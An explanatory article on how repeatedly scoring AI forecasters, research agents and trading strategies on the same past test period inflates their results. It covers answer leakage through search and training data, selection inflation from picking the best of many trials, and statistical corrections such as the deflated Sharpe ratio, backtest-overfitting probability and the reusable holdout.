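# Overfitting to reused test periods when evaluating AI forecasters and research agents

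## What it means to reuse a test period

An AI forecaster is a system, usually a large language model with some software around it, that assigns probabilities to events whose outcomes aren't yet known, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June or who will win an election. A research agent is a related system that runs its own experiments, such as training a series of machine-learning models or testing trading rules, to find something that predicts well. Developers improve both in much the same way, by scoring many versions on data whose answers they already have and keeping the version that scores best. The best score reflects both skill and luck, and the share due to luck tends to grow with the number of versions they try.

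### Scoring a forecaster on the past

The usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster that gives an event an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If one of two such events happens, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

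The cleanest way to obtain a Brier score is a live test, in which the forecaster answers questions whose answers nobody knows yet and is scored once they resolve. Developers object to the wait. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, explains in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that a team that changes a prompt today must wait a few months for a live tournament to show whether the change helped, and by then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have all changed too. On questions that have already resolved, the team can score the same change within hours.

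So teams test the system on a held-out period, a stretch of past time whose outcomes they keep from it. They run the system as if the period were just beginning and score it on what happened next. People in finance call this a backtest. Answering resolved questions using only information from before they resolved is usually called pastcasting. FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) is a pastcasting benchmark.

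Between one run and the next a team can change the model, the prompt or the scaffold, meaning the software that gives the model its tools, search, memory and instructions. Each version that it scores on the held-out period is a trial, whether or not anyone ever reports the result. Trials add up quickly. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, built an optimizer that wrote 25 prompts, scored each on 112 questions, produced another 25 by altering and combining the five best, and carried on until it had tried 100. (Wilson's questions were still open, and the optimizer scored prompts against the human crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. That is quicker even than a backtest, and the loop is the same.)

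### Training, validation and test data

The standard precaution in machine learning is to divide the data into three sets. Developers fit a model on training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and save the test data for a final measurement. When the data are ordered in time, the validation period normally follows the training period, and the test period comes last. According to *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, the third set is needed because choosing among many variants often picks one that did well by chance, and its later performance is often lower than the score that led to its selection.

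Wilson kept to this division and tested the top few prompts on 230 separate questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the top two scored 21.5 and 19.7, against 15.0 for the prompt that the search started from (higher is better). For DeepSeek-R1, the top two scored 16.3 and 18.1, against 20.3 for the starting prompt. The margins of error overlap, so the top DeepSeek prompts may be no worse than the starting prompt, but they showed no improvement over it despite ranking highest out of 100 in the search.

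A test set stops being a test set once a team acts on its scores. If the team looks at the result, adjusts the prompt and looks again, it is using the test set for tuning. The Edinburgh notes describe how this can happen even to careful people, because no single re-run or peek seems to matter but the effects build up. Google's *Datasets*, a unit of its machine-learning course, warns that test and validation sets "wear out" with repeated use and recommends collecting new data. For a forecaster, that means waiting for more events to happen, which is the delay the team was trying to avoid by testing on past questions.

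### Leakage, selection inflation and a changed world

A forecaster can score better on past questions than on later ones for three different reasons, and a hypothetical forecaster called Osprey helps to distinguish them. Osprey's language model was trained on data up to December 2025. In the summer of 2026, its developers test it on 200 questions that opened and resolved between January and June. They write 50 prompts and run each on all 200 questions, and the best prompt scores 0.14.

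Much of that turns out to be leakage, meaning that information from after the simulated date reached the system. Osprey searches the web through a filter that should hide everything newer than the question, but it lets through old pages that their publishers later updated with the result. The developers replace the web search with an archive of pages saved at the time. The 50 prompts now average 0.20, and the best scores 0.19.

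That 0.19 still overstates Osprey's accuracy. Suppose all 50 prompts are equally useful, and each would score 0.20 over an endless supply of similar questions. Their scores on any particular 200 questions will vary a little by chance. For example, a prompt that nudges Osprey towards higher probabilities will do better if unusually many of those questions resolved yes. The developers report the lowest of the 50 scores, but they should expect the same prompt to score 0.20 on a fresh batch of questions from the same months. The 0.01 difference is selection inflation, the part of the best trial's score that comes from picking the luckiest of many. It arises even though no information from the future was involved and each of the 50 scores, taken alone, was a fair measurement.

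A hundredth of a Brier point is about the size of the differences that developers compete over. FutureSearch, for example, reports a lead of 0.010 over the strongest single-model agent it compared on its own benchmark.

In the autumn Osprey goes live and scores 0.23. Through the spring, central banks had left interest rates alone and governments had stayed in office, so a forecaster that leaned towards "no change" did well. By October that habit is costing it. Its training data are also ten months old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026)

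 cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which language models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Markets add another way for the world to change. As FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* notes, a profitable pattern can simply break because other traders notice it.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The archive stopped the leak but didn't correct for the choice among 50 prompts. If the developers had settled on a single prompt in advance, they would have avoided selection inflation, but the leaky search would still have improved that prompt's score. A live test prevents leakage because the answers don't exist yet, but it still produces selection inflation if the team enters 50 versions and reports only the best score. None of these measures would have kept interest rates from changing. A change in conditions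 can also make the live score better than the backtest. If the autumn had been easy to forecast, Osprey might have scored 0.17 live, and its developers would have concluded that the backtest had understated its skill.

The problems can also make each other worse. While the search was leaking, the best-scoring prompt was probably the one that made Osprey search most persistently, because persistent searching turned up the most leaked pages. The loop would then have selected prompts that were good at finding leaks.

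### How past questions leak their answers

Leakage is the best documented of the three for AI forecasters. The main survey is *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They found that answers can leak through the choice of questions, search and the model's training.

The choice of questions is the least obvious route, because it can give away the answers. A backtest limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024 can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the war had already begun, since a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues,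 the figure was at least 10%. If a forecaster would otherwise have received an average penalty of 0.20 on such questions, getting them all right would lower its overall average by about 0.008 on the Halawi set and 0.02 on the Tao set. The remedy is to include only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of the test.

Questions that a language model writes from news reports after the events have a related fault, because news is mostly about things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

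Search leaks later information more blatantly. Publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars show current headlines beside old articles, and search engines often cannot determine when a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024 and found an article dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even when a page's date is accurate, its high ranking can hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

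These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 393 resolved Metaculus questions. The study ran date-limited searches for each question and used a language model to grade about 39,000 pages from Google for information from after the date limit. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A model then forecast 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.242 with leak-free pages, hardly better than answering 50% to every question, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most (lower is better). The search had turned up the answer to all 93 questions, so the difference shows how much a leak improves the score when there is one, not how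 much leaks distort a backtest on average.

Even a partial leak can greatly improve a forecast's Brier score, because the score squares the error. Suppose an event happens, and the forecast without the leak would have been 60%, for a score of 0.16. A leaked clue that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80%, improves the score to 0.04, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general rule that moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its original score.

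The remaining route is the model's training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, but mainly to tell users when answers may be out of date, and later rounds of training can add newer information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. The instructions that a company adds to its model can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, though the model's own cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest starting the test period a few months after the stated cutoff, or at the model's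 release.

They also say they have no proof that these faults inflated any published result, though a forecaster could have exploited them.

Newer tests include careful safeguards against leakage of later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that discards pages with later content, date limits on the other tools, and a block on sites that would show the answer. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays 88 days of news, uses a stored collection of 7.36 million articles instead of outside search services. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a frozen copy of public Reddit and lets it read only posts from before the simulated date. With enough of this work, a team can greatly reduce leakage through search, but it can still overfit to the test period by trying 500 prompts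 on the clean archive and reporting the best result.

### Why the drop in score does not settle it

A gap between a backtest and later results is not enough to show overfitting. Zhang and Stadie show that a similar comparison can badly mislead about leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. An auditor would normally read that pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute it to recency, because a model legitimately has better information about the weeks just after its cutoff than about later months. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from recency, however many questions there are, and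 that an auditor needs an outside reference, such as a second model known to be free of leakage. Using such references, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the simple comparison would have flagged, though their method can miss small effects.

Selection inflation has the same difficulty. Osprey's developers saw scores of 0.14 in the summer and 0.23 in the autumn, but they could not tell from those two numbers that choosing among 50 prompts accounted for 0.01 of the gap. To find that out, they would need to know how many trials led to the winner, how much each trial drew on the scores of earlier ones, and how much independent evidence the 200 questions provide, given that a single election can decide many of them at once, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

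## How choosing the best of many attempts raises a score

Osprey's 50 prompts were equally good, but the best still scored 0.01 better than the average. The expected size of such a lead depends on how many trials the team ran and how widely chance alone spreads their scores. Most of the relevant statistics come from finance, where analysts can simulate a new trading strategy on old prices within seconds, and choosing one that was merely lucky loses money.

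### The expected best of N trials

Suppose a team scores N independent trials, none of which has any skill, and their scores scatter around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation s. The average trial scores zero. The best one should score about s × K(N), where

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues derive the formula in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) and apply it to trading strategies.

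With ten trials, the first term contains the level that a single trial has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. About one of the ten should exceed it, so the best trial will usually land near it. The best trial's average is higher than this level because it can land far above it but rarely far below. The second term contains a higher level, 1.79, which a single trial has about a 1-in-27 chance of exceeding (27 is roughly ten times e). The maximum of many bell-curve draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean lies a fraction γ (about 0.577) of the way from the first level to the second. The best of ten trials therefore averages about 1.28 + 0.577 × (1.79 − 1.28) = 1.57 standard deviations above the mean.

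K is 2.28 for 50 trials and 3.26 for 1,000. The approximation is good even for modest N. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog tutorial with code, compares the approximation with 10,000 simulated searches of 100 trials each. The formula gives an expected best of 2.53, and the simulation gives 2.50.

K grows roughly as √(2 ln N), because the tail of a bell curve shrinks like e^(−z²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N). This is an upper bound, which for 50 trials is 2.80, against the 2.28 above. The growth is slow, so ten trials already produce almost half the inflation that a thousand do, and a team can't protect itself just by keeping its search small.

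### How long a backtest has to be

The usual score for a trading strategy is its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Analysts normally quote it per year, so a ratio of 1 means the average yearly gain above that rate is as large as the typical yearly swing around it.

If a strategy's annual returns have standard deviation σ, their average over y years has standard deviation σ/√y. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by σ, so a strategy whose true ratio is zero will have a measured ratio about 1/√y away from zero, which is 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. The best of N such strategies should therefore show a ratio of about K(N)/√y.

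Bailey and colleagues turn this around to ask how much data an investor should demand. If a Sharpe ratio of S would impress the investor, the luckiest of N worthless strategies should not be expected to reach S. Setting K(N)/√y equal to S and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length:

y = (K(N)/S)²

For 45 trials, K is 2.24 and its square is 5.0. So with five years of data, a team that tries 45 independent strategies should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none of them works. With two years of data, seven trials are enough to produce the same result. A team that wants to try 1,000 strategies needs almost 11 years of data to keep the expected best ratio from exceeding 1.

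At exactly this minimum length, a worthless search will still produce a ratio above 1 more than four times in ten, since 1 is the average result. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition.

They also show how easily a search can find a plausible strategy in random data. They generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test, which assumes only one trial, put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. In a similar demonstration in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016), the best rule on random prices had a ratio of 1.59 on the data used to choose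 it and −0.18 on the data that followed.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Minimum backtest length is a planning rule. For judging a strategy that has already won a search, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a statistic that compares the winner with the best that luck should have produced:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + ¼(kurt − 1) × SR²) ), where SR₀ = √V × K(N)

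SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, usually per day, and SR₀ is the threshold it has to exceed. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all N trials. Multiplying their standard deviation, √V, by K(N) gives SR₀, the highest Sharpe ratio expected among N worthless strategies. With a single trial, SR₀ would be zero.

T is the number of returns in the record. A longer record makes the same lead over SR₀ more convincing, because random variation averages out over more returns.

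The long square root adjusts for the shape of the returns, and for a bell curve it is close to 1. Skewness is negative when a strategy has many small gains and an occasional large loss, as a seller of insurance does. Such a strategy can look excellent for years because the large loss hasn't happened yet. Kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur, and is 3 for a bell curve. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the denominator larger and pull the result towards one half. Φ converts the expression into a number between 0 and 1.

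The tutorial works through an example in which the best of 100 trials is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days. The trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, so the best of 100 trials with no skill would be expected to score √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79. The strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.90, below the usual 0.95 standard even though the raw score is very high. If the returns had followed a bell curve, it would have been 0.94, so most of the reduction comes from choosing among 100 trials.

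A value of 0.5 means that the winner did exactly as well as the luckiest worthless strategy would be expected to do. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), a study of trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, reports 0.423 for the best of 901 policies. That policy made money in the backtest, but less than would be expected from luck alone after so many attempts.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is one minus a p-value, so it measures how surprising the result would be if the strategy had no skill, after allowing for the number of trials. People usually read it as the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, but calculating that probability also requires knowing how common skilled strategies are. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios. The paper keeps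 the deflated ratio and adds methods that estimate what share of apparent discoveries are false.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated ratio uses a formula to account for luck. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) instead tests directly whether the trial that wins on part of the record also does well on the rest. Its procedure, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, divides the record into an even number of blocks, picks the winner on half of them, and ranks that winner against the other trials on the remaining half. It repeats this for every possible choice of half. The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, is the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median trial on the half not used to pick it.

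Here is a made-up record of three strategies over four periods, with returns in per cent:

| Strategy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 5 | −2 |

There are six ways to choose two periods out of four. Adding up the returns in each half gives:

| Periods used to choose | Totals for A, B, C | Winner | Totals for A, B, C in the other periods | Winner's place there |
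|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6, 4, −1 | A | −2, 4, 3 | last |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 3, 4 | C | 2, 5, −2 | last |
| 1 and 4 | 6, 5, −3 | A | −2, 3, 5 | last |
| 2 and 3 | −2, 3, 5 | C | 6, 5, −3 | last |
| 2 and 4 | 2, 5, −2 | B | 2, 3, 4 | second |
| 3 and 4 | −2, 4, 3 | B | 6, 4, −1 | second |

With three strategies, only last place is below the median. The winner comes last in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. (The published procedure also converts each rank into log-odds, which are negative below the median, so that an analyst can look at the whole distribution.)

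Strategy B earned the most over all four periods, so a team with the full record would choose it, and nothing in the table suggests that this would be a mistake. The PBO is high because the selection method, when applied to only half of the record, usually selects A or C, which each had one period of very high earnings.

For real data, Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits. They applied this to their random-price example, where the best monthly rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and found a PBO of 55%. When they generated new prices with a genuine monthly pattern, the best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

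PBO is easy to misread. If all the trials are skilful to about the same degree, the winner on one half is no more likely than any other to win on the second half, so PBO is high even though every trial is worth using. The two halves also come from one fixed record, so a strategy with more than its share of good days in one half has fewer in the other. Bailey and colleagues adjusted 100 random strategies so that each had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full record. PBO was close to 100%, although on new data the winner would have beaten the median about half the time.

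A team can also distort the result by leaving out failures or adding strategies that were never going to work, since either changes the median that the winner has to beat. A team that uses PBO to steer its search will overfit to PBO. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) objects that many of the splits test on earlier data than they train on, and that thousands of splits provide far less evidence than thousands of independent tests would, because they reuse the same blocks.

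### The Reality Check and the haircut

Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, is older than these methods and makes fewer assumptions than the deflated ratio. It tests whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark, such as holding cash. As Koshiyama and Firoozye describe it, the analyst first records the margin by which the best strategy beat the benchmark. The analyst then builds an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, allowing repeats and using the same days for every strategy. For each strategy, the analyst subtracts its real average performance from its performance in the artificial history, which removes the strategy's skill and leaves only luck. The analyst records the largest of these remainders and repeats this many times with new artificial histories. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest remainder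 exceeds the best strategy's real margin.

Each artificial history uses the same days for all the strategies, so two near-identical strategies rise and fall together and count as little more than one. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how similar they are. But the test needs the full series of returns for every trial, including those the team abandoned.

White's test treats every strategy as though it were truly as good as the benchmark, even if it lost heavily. A few poor but volatile strategies can therefore raise the score needed to pass, so that a good strategy fails. Peter Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test, from 2005, reduces their influence. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes the change as re-centring the distribution of results expected from luck, which makes the test better at detecting real skill.

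Many investors use a cruder correction and halve any Sharpe ratio from a backtest. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) calculates the "haircut" instead. If one worthless strategy has probability p of doing as well as the winner did, then at least one of N independent worthless strategies does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The reduced Sharpe ratio is the one that would have this larger probability in a single test. For example, a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008. After 200 trials the p-value rises to 0.15, which in a single test corresponds to a ratio of only 0.32.

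The haircut in that case is about 60%, but the percentage is smaller for higher ratios. By the same method, a ratio of 1.0 would fall only to about 0.7, while a ratio of 0.5 would fall almost to zero. Halving every ratio therefore cuts the strongest results too much and the marginal ones too little.

The simple formula assumes independent trials, so Harvey and Liu also offer three standard corrections that do not require this, and these can give different results. In Harvey and Liu's example of six strategies, five pass the usual 5% test when each is tested alone. Only one still passes after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of trials. Two pass after Holm's correction, and four pass under a third method, which tolerates a small share of false discoveries. Which correction to use depends on how harmful a false discovery would be.

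### The same arithmetic for forecasters

K(N) applies to forecasting scores as well as financial results. A forecasting team that tries a new prompt will usually run it on the same questions as its current system and calculate the improvement in Brier score on each one. Pairing the scores removes much of the noise, since a surprising outcome worsens both versions' scores. The remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, judging by a confidence interval that FutureSearch published.

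If the team averages these differences over 200 independent questions, the average has a standard deviation of 0.065/√200 = 0.0046. With 50 equally good prompts, the best should appear to beat the current system by 2.28 × 0.0046, or about 0.010. Osprey's developers encountered this inflation. On 1,900 questions, the standard deviation is 0.0015 and the apparent gain is about 0.003.

Those figures assume that the 50 differences are independent, but they are correlated because the team subtracts every prompt's score from the same baseline score. If the current system happened to do badly on these questions, all 50 prompts look better than they are. Suppose the baseline and the prompts each have independent luck with the same variance v. Each difference then has variance 2v, and any two differences share the baseline's v, so their correlation is one half. Picking the best prompt exploits only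 the prompts' own luck, since the baseline's luck affects every difference equally. The standard deviation of the prompts' luck is smaller than that of the differences by a factor of √2, so the expected gains fall to about 0.007 and 0.002.

| Equally good prompts | K(N) | 200 questions: independent | 200 questions: shared baseline | 1,900 questions: independent | 1,900 questions: shared baseline |
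|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The number of questions matters much more than the number of prompts. Trying 1,000 prompts instead of 50 raises the expected inflation of the best score by about 40%, while using 200 questions instead of 1,900 triples it.

A team can also use the formula to plan how many questions it needs, as an investor uses minimum backtest length to plan how much data to test on. With a shared baseline, limiting the expected inflation from picking the best of 50 prompts to 0.005 takes about 440 independent questions. Limiting it to 0.001 takes about 11,000, because a fivefold reduction requires 25 times as many questions.

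All of this assumes that the prompts are equally good, which is the worst case. Usually some prompts really are better, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracy varies between prompts as much as luck does, and both follow bell curves, then luck accounts for, on average, half of the winner's lead over the average prompt. The team was right to search and pick the winner, but it would be wrong to report the winning score as the accuracy it expects on new questions.

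### Why similar trials count as fewer

Fifty prompts that differ only by a comma will give nearly identical forecasts, so the best of them will score barely higher than the others and the fifty amount to one trial. Most searches fall between this case and fully independent trials, so statisticians use an effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would inflate the best score by the same amount.

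When every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, the expected best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent trials. The 50 prompts compared with a shared baseline have a pairwise correlation of one half, so their expected best is 0.71 × 2.28 = 1.61 standard deviations, about the same as for 11 independent trials.

If the 8,800 trading rules in the random-price search had been independent, the best would have been expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 over those four years. It had 1.27, which is roughly what 100 independent trials would be expected to produce. This estimate is rough and comes from a single search. The best ratio was lower because many of the rules owned the stock on mostly the same days, as when two rules both buy on day 11 but one holds for four days and the other for five.

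Analysts estimate the effective number of trials from the correlations among them. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) applies a related method to the settings its search varied, so that similar settings don't count separately. Others don't adjust N and accept that the correction will be too severe. *VST* (2026), which chose from 852 overlapping portfolios, treats them as independent and describes the resulting bar as an upper bound.

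An analyst can also correct for the same overlap twice. When trials share some of their luck, their scores lie closer together, so the spread measured across them is already smaller. For the 50 prompts on 200 questions, the measured spread would be about 0.0033 rather than 0.0046. Multiplying it by K(50) gives the correct inflation, 0.007. Also reducing the number of trials from 50 to 11 would give 0.005, which is too low.

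### When nobody recorded the trials

Every method above needs information about the trials that lost. Without it, a lucky winner and a skilful one can look alike. Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with an old fraud. A swindler emails a market forecast to a large number of people, telling half that prices will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. Each month after that, the swindler writes only to those who received the correct forecast and splits them in half again. If the swindler starts with 1,024 people, after ten months one person will have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, with no way of knowing about the other 1,023.

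An honest team that keeps no log has a similar problem with its own results. The tutorial's strategy had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90 after 100 trials. With the same spread across trials, it would have been 0.99 after ten trials and 0.64 after 1,000. The same returns could therefore be strong evidence of skill or hardly any, depending on a number the team may no longer know. K(N) grows slowly enough that a rough count is much better than none, but when a result is near the threshold, whether it passes depends on the team's guess about N.

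The spread of Sharpe ratios across trials is just as hard to reconstruct. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) calculates a deflated Sharpe ratio for a rule about when to sell, and estimates the spread from seven variants of that rule because they were the only trials that could be rerun. Earlier trials also varied other parts of the strategy, so their Sharpe ratios may have differed more widely, and the paper therefore calls the figure an approximation. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) has a complete count of its trials but scored most of them on measures other than the Sharpe ratio, so it uses a theoretical variance instead.

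When the history of trials is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary scores and intervals and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study. It is better to log every trial from the start. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) does this for trading strategies written by language models, using software that automatically records each strategy it scores.

A log can't include everything that counts as a trial. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether analysts who study the same market data should be penalized for one another's attempts, and whether anyone can design a strategy without already knowing some financial history. Forecasting teams face the same problem. A team might start from a prompt that a rival published after it scored best in a search on the same past questions. The team might log only one trial, but the prompt's score would still include the luck from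 all the rival's trials.

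## What happens when each attempt learns from the last

K(N) applies when the team could have listed every trial before scoring any of them, as with Osprey's 50 prompts. Most teams instead use earlier scores to write each new prompt, as Wilson's optimizer did. In the worst case, this adaptive reuse of the test data inflates scores far more than picking the best from a fixed list.

### From a list to a tree

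Suppose a system's loss on each question lies between 0 and 1 and the questions are independent. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed system's average loss on n questions is more than ε away from its true average is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For a list of k systems, the chance that at least one is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

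ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

So the error grows like √(log k / n). For 50 systems, 2,000 questions and δ = 0.05, it is at most 0.044. For 5,000 systems, that limit rises only to 0.055.

Multiplying by k is valid because none of the systems depends on the test questions. If the team writes its second prompt after seeing the first one's score, the second prompt does depend on them, because a different score would have led to a different prompt. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, describe the possibilities as a tree. A test of n yes-or-no questions has n + 1 possible scores, and each could lead to a different second system. Each of those systems also has n + 1 possible scores, and so on. After k rounds, the tree contains up to about (n + 1)^k systems that the team could have tested.

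The tree as a whole doesn't depend on how the questions resolved, so the argument for a fixed list still works with (n + 1)^k in place of k. This replaces log k in the bound with k log(n + 1). Ignoring the log(n + 1) factor, the bound grows like √(k/n), which is exponentially worse in k than the bound for a fixed list.

Even a complete log of trials can therefore understate the problem, because it records only the path the team took through the tree. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) discusses the same difficulty in scientific studies, where a significance test doesn't account for the many other analyses a researcher could have chosen. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

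### A vote among lucky guesses

A simple attack shows that the worst case can really happen. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe it for a competition in which the organizer hides the answers to n yes-or-no questions and reports the score of each submission:

1. Submit k lists of answers chosen by coin flips.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

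On 2,000 questions, a random list typically scores about 1.1 percentage points above or below 50%, and the lists the attacker keeps average 50.9%. Each kept list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any of these questions, and a majority vote combines these small advantages. If the attacker submits 500 lists and keeps about 250, the vote should get 61% of the answers right. On new questions it would get 50%, because all its answers came from coin flips.

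| Random lists submitted | Expected score of the best list | Expected score of the vote | Either one on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | 53.4% | 61% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 53.9% | 71% | 50% |

The vote's advantage grows like √(k/n), as in the upper bound, even though only the final submission adapts to the scores. With 50 lists, the vote is barely better than the best single list, so adaptivity is mostly a problem in long searches.

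An honest team can do something similar to this attack while following good practice. Suppose Osprey's developers test ten extra instructions separately and combine those that improved the Brier score into one prompt. If the instructions are useless and each one shifts the score by chance with a standard deviation of 0.001, the best one should appear to improve the score by 0.0016. Combining all those that seemed to help should appear to improve it by about 0.004, if their effects are additive.

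Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who uses the same held-out data to build a classifier and to test it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although any classifier's true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. The analyst had used the held-out set to check that each pattern in the training data was real, which seems to be what a held-out set is for.

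### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely. To check a system on the held-out data, the analyst submits it to the algorithm, which does the following:

1. Compute the system's average score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, return the training score.
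3. Otherwise, return the held-out score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

(The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst can't learn much from which side of it a system falls on.)

An analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the held-out data, and so cannot overfit to it. When the results don't hold up, the noise protects the data. Adding noise this way comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. The noise is large enough that changing a single record would barely affect the probability of any answer. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same six researchers, had shown that this also prevents overfitting, because an analyst can't exploit the quirks of individual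 records if the answers hardly depend on any one record.

With Thresholdout, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit the training data too often. In the simulation, it prevented the false 63% result. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

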